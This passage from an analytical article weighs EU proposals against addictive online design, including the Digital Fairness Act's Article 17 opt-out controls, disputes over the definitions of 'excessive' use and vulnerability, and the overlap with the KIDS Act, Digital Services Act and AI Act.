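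The objection about diagnosis is weaker against the legal tests than against the word "addictive", because neither proposal would require anyone to be ill. Consumer law already bans fake "last one in stock" warnings without proof that they cause a disorder, because they lead people into decisions they would not otherwise make. But "addictive" suggests a medical finding, and a plainer term would have been easier to defend. *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the features, their psychological mechanisms, gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

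ITIF's objection to "excessive" is stronger, because two hours of video may be too much for one person but not for another. A regulator could measure use against each person's own intention. It could ask people how long they want to spend on an app, randomly turn autoplay off for half of them, and compare how far each group exceeds its intended time. This would also partly answer the comparison with books. A novel can keep someone up all night, but it doesn't adjust itself to the reader after millions of trials. A definition based only on the amount of use doesn't capture that difference.

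### Whether a switch is enough

European Digital Rights (EDRi) has the opposite complaint. Earlier in the year, its *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) asked for the law to presume addictive design unfair in some cases, such as when it removes the cues that prompt people to stop. It also asked for features that encourage spending time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the group, compares Article 17 to cookie banners. She expects companies to make the controls tiresome to use, users to blame the law, and politicians then to weaken it.

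The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal counters that in the public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical users, so it is weak evidence of what most adults want.

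Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the proposal as proportionate. She said that many consumers want these features and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency". Her argument would be stronger if people used such controls, but almost no teenagers turned on Meta's optional break reminder. The Commission would be relying on adults to behave differently, which they may.

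In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features to need explicit consent, and non-personalised recommendations to be the default. Changing the default would affect Russell's third step far more than Article 17 would, because most people keep the default and the system would have no profile from which to learn what changes them. Not all consumer groups agree with EDRi. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), issued the day before the bill was published, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports the bill as a way to give people back control of their time and money.

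Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, had traced the problem to the incentives of business models that depend on engagement. A company that must offer a switch for autoplay still has those incentives and can look for a feature that the rules do not yet list.

### Disputed definitions and overlapping laws

Some features that Article 17 covers might already be unlawful as manipulative interfaces or unfair practices. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that offering an off-switch does not excuse them. Otherwise, a platform accused of manipulation could cite the switch as a defence, even if hardly anyone had opened that setting.

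Lawyers also differ over who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) would include people in "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The Commission reads Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act as not covering loneliness. The proposed Article 5(3) could cover it, but only when it is grave enough to impair the person's judgement.

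Sibony and colleagues also object to the scope of the Digital Fairness Act. They consider its title misleading because the Act would govern unfair practices in ordinary shops too. They would let the Commission update the entire list of banned practices, not only the digital part.

The KIDS Act would leave enforcement to the existing authorities, which would supervise platforms under the Digital Services Act and chatbots under the AI Act. Galissaire warns that one design feature may fall under the KIDS Act, both of these laws and consumer law at once. A teenager's endless feed could then be a systemic risk, a breach of Article 9 and an unfair commercial practice, and the authorities would have to agree on who acts first.
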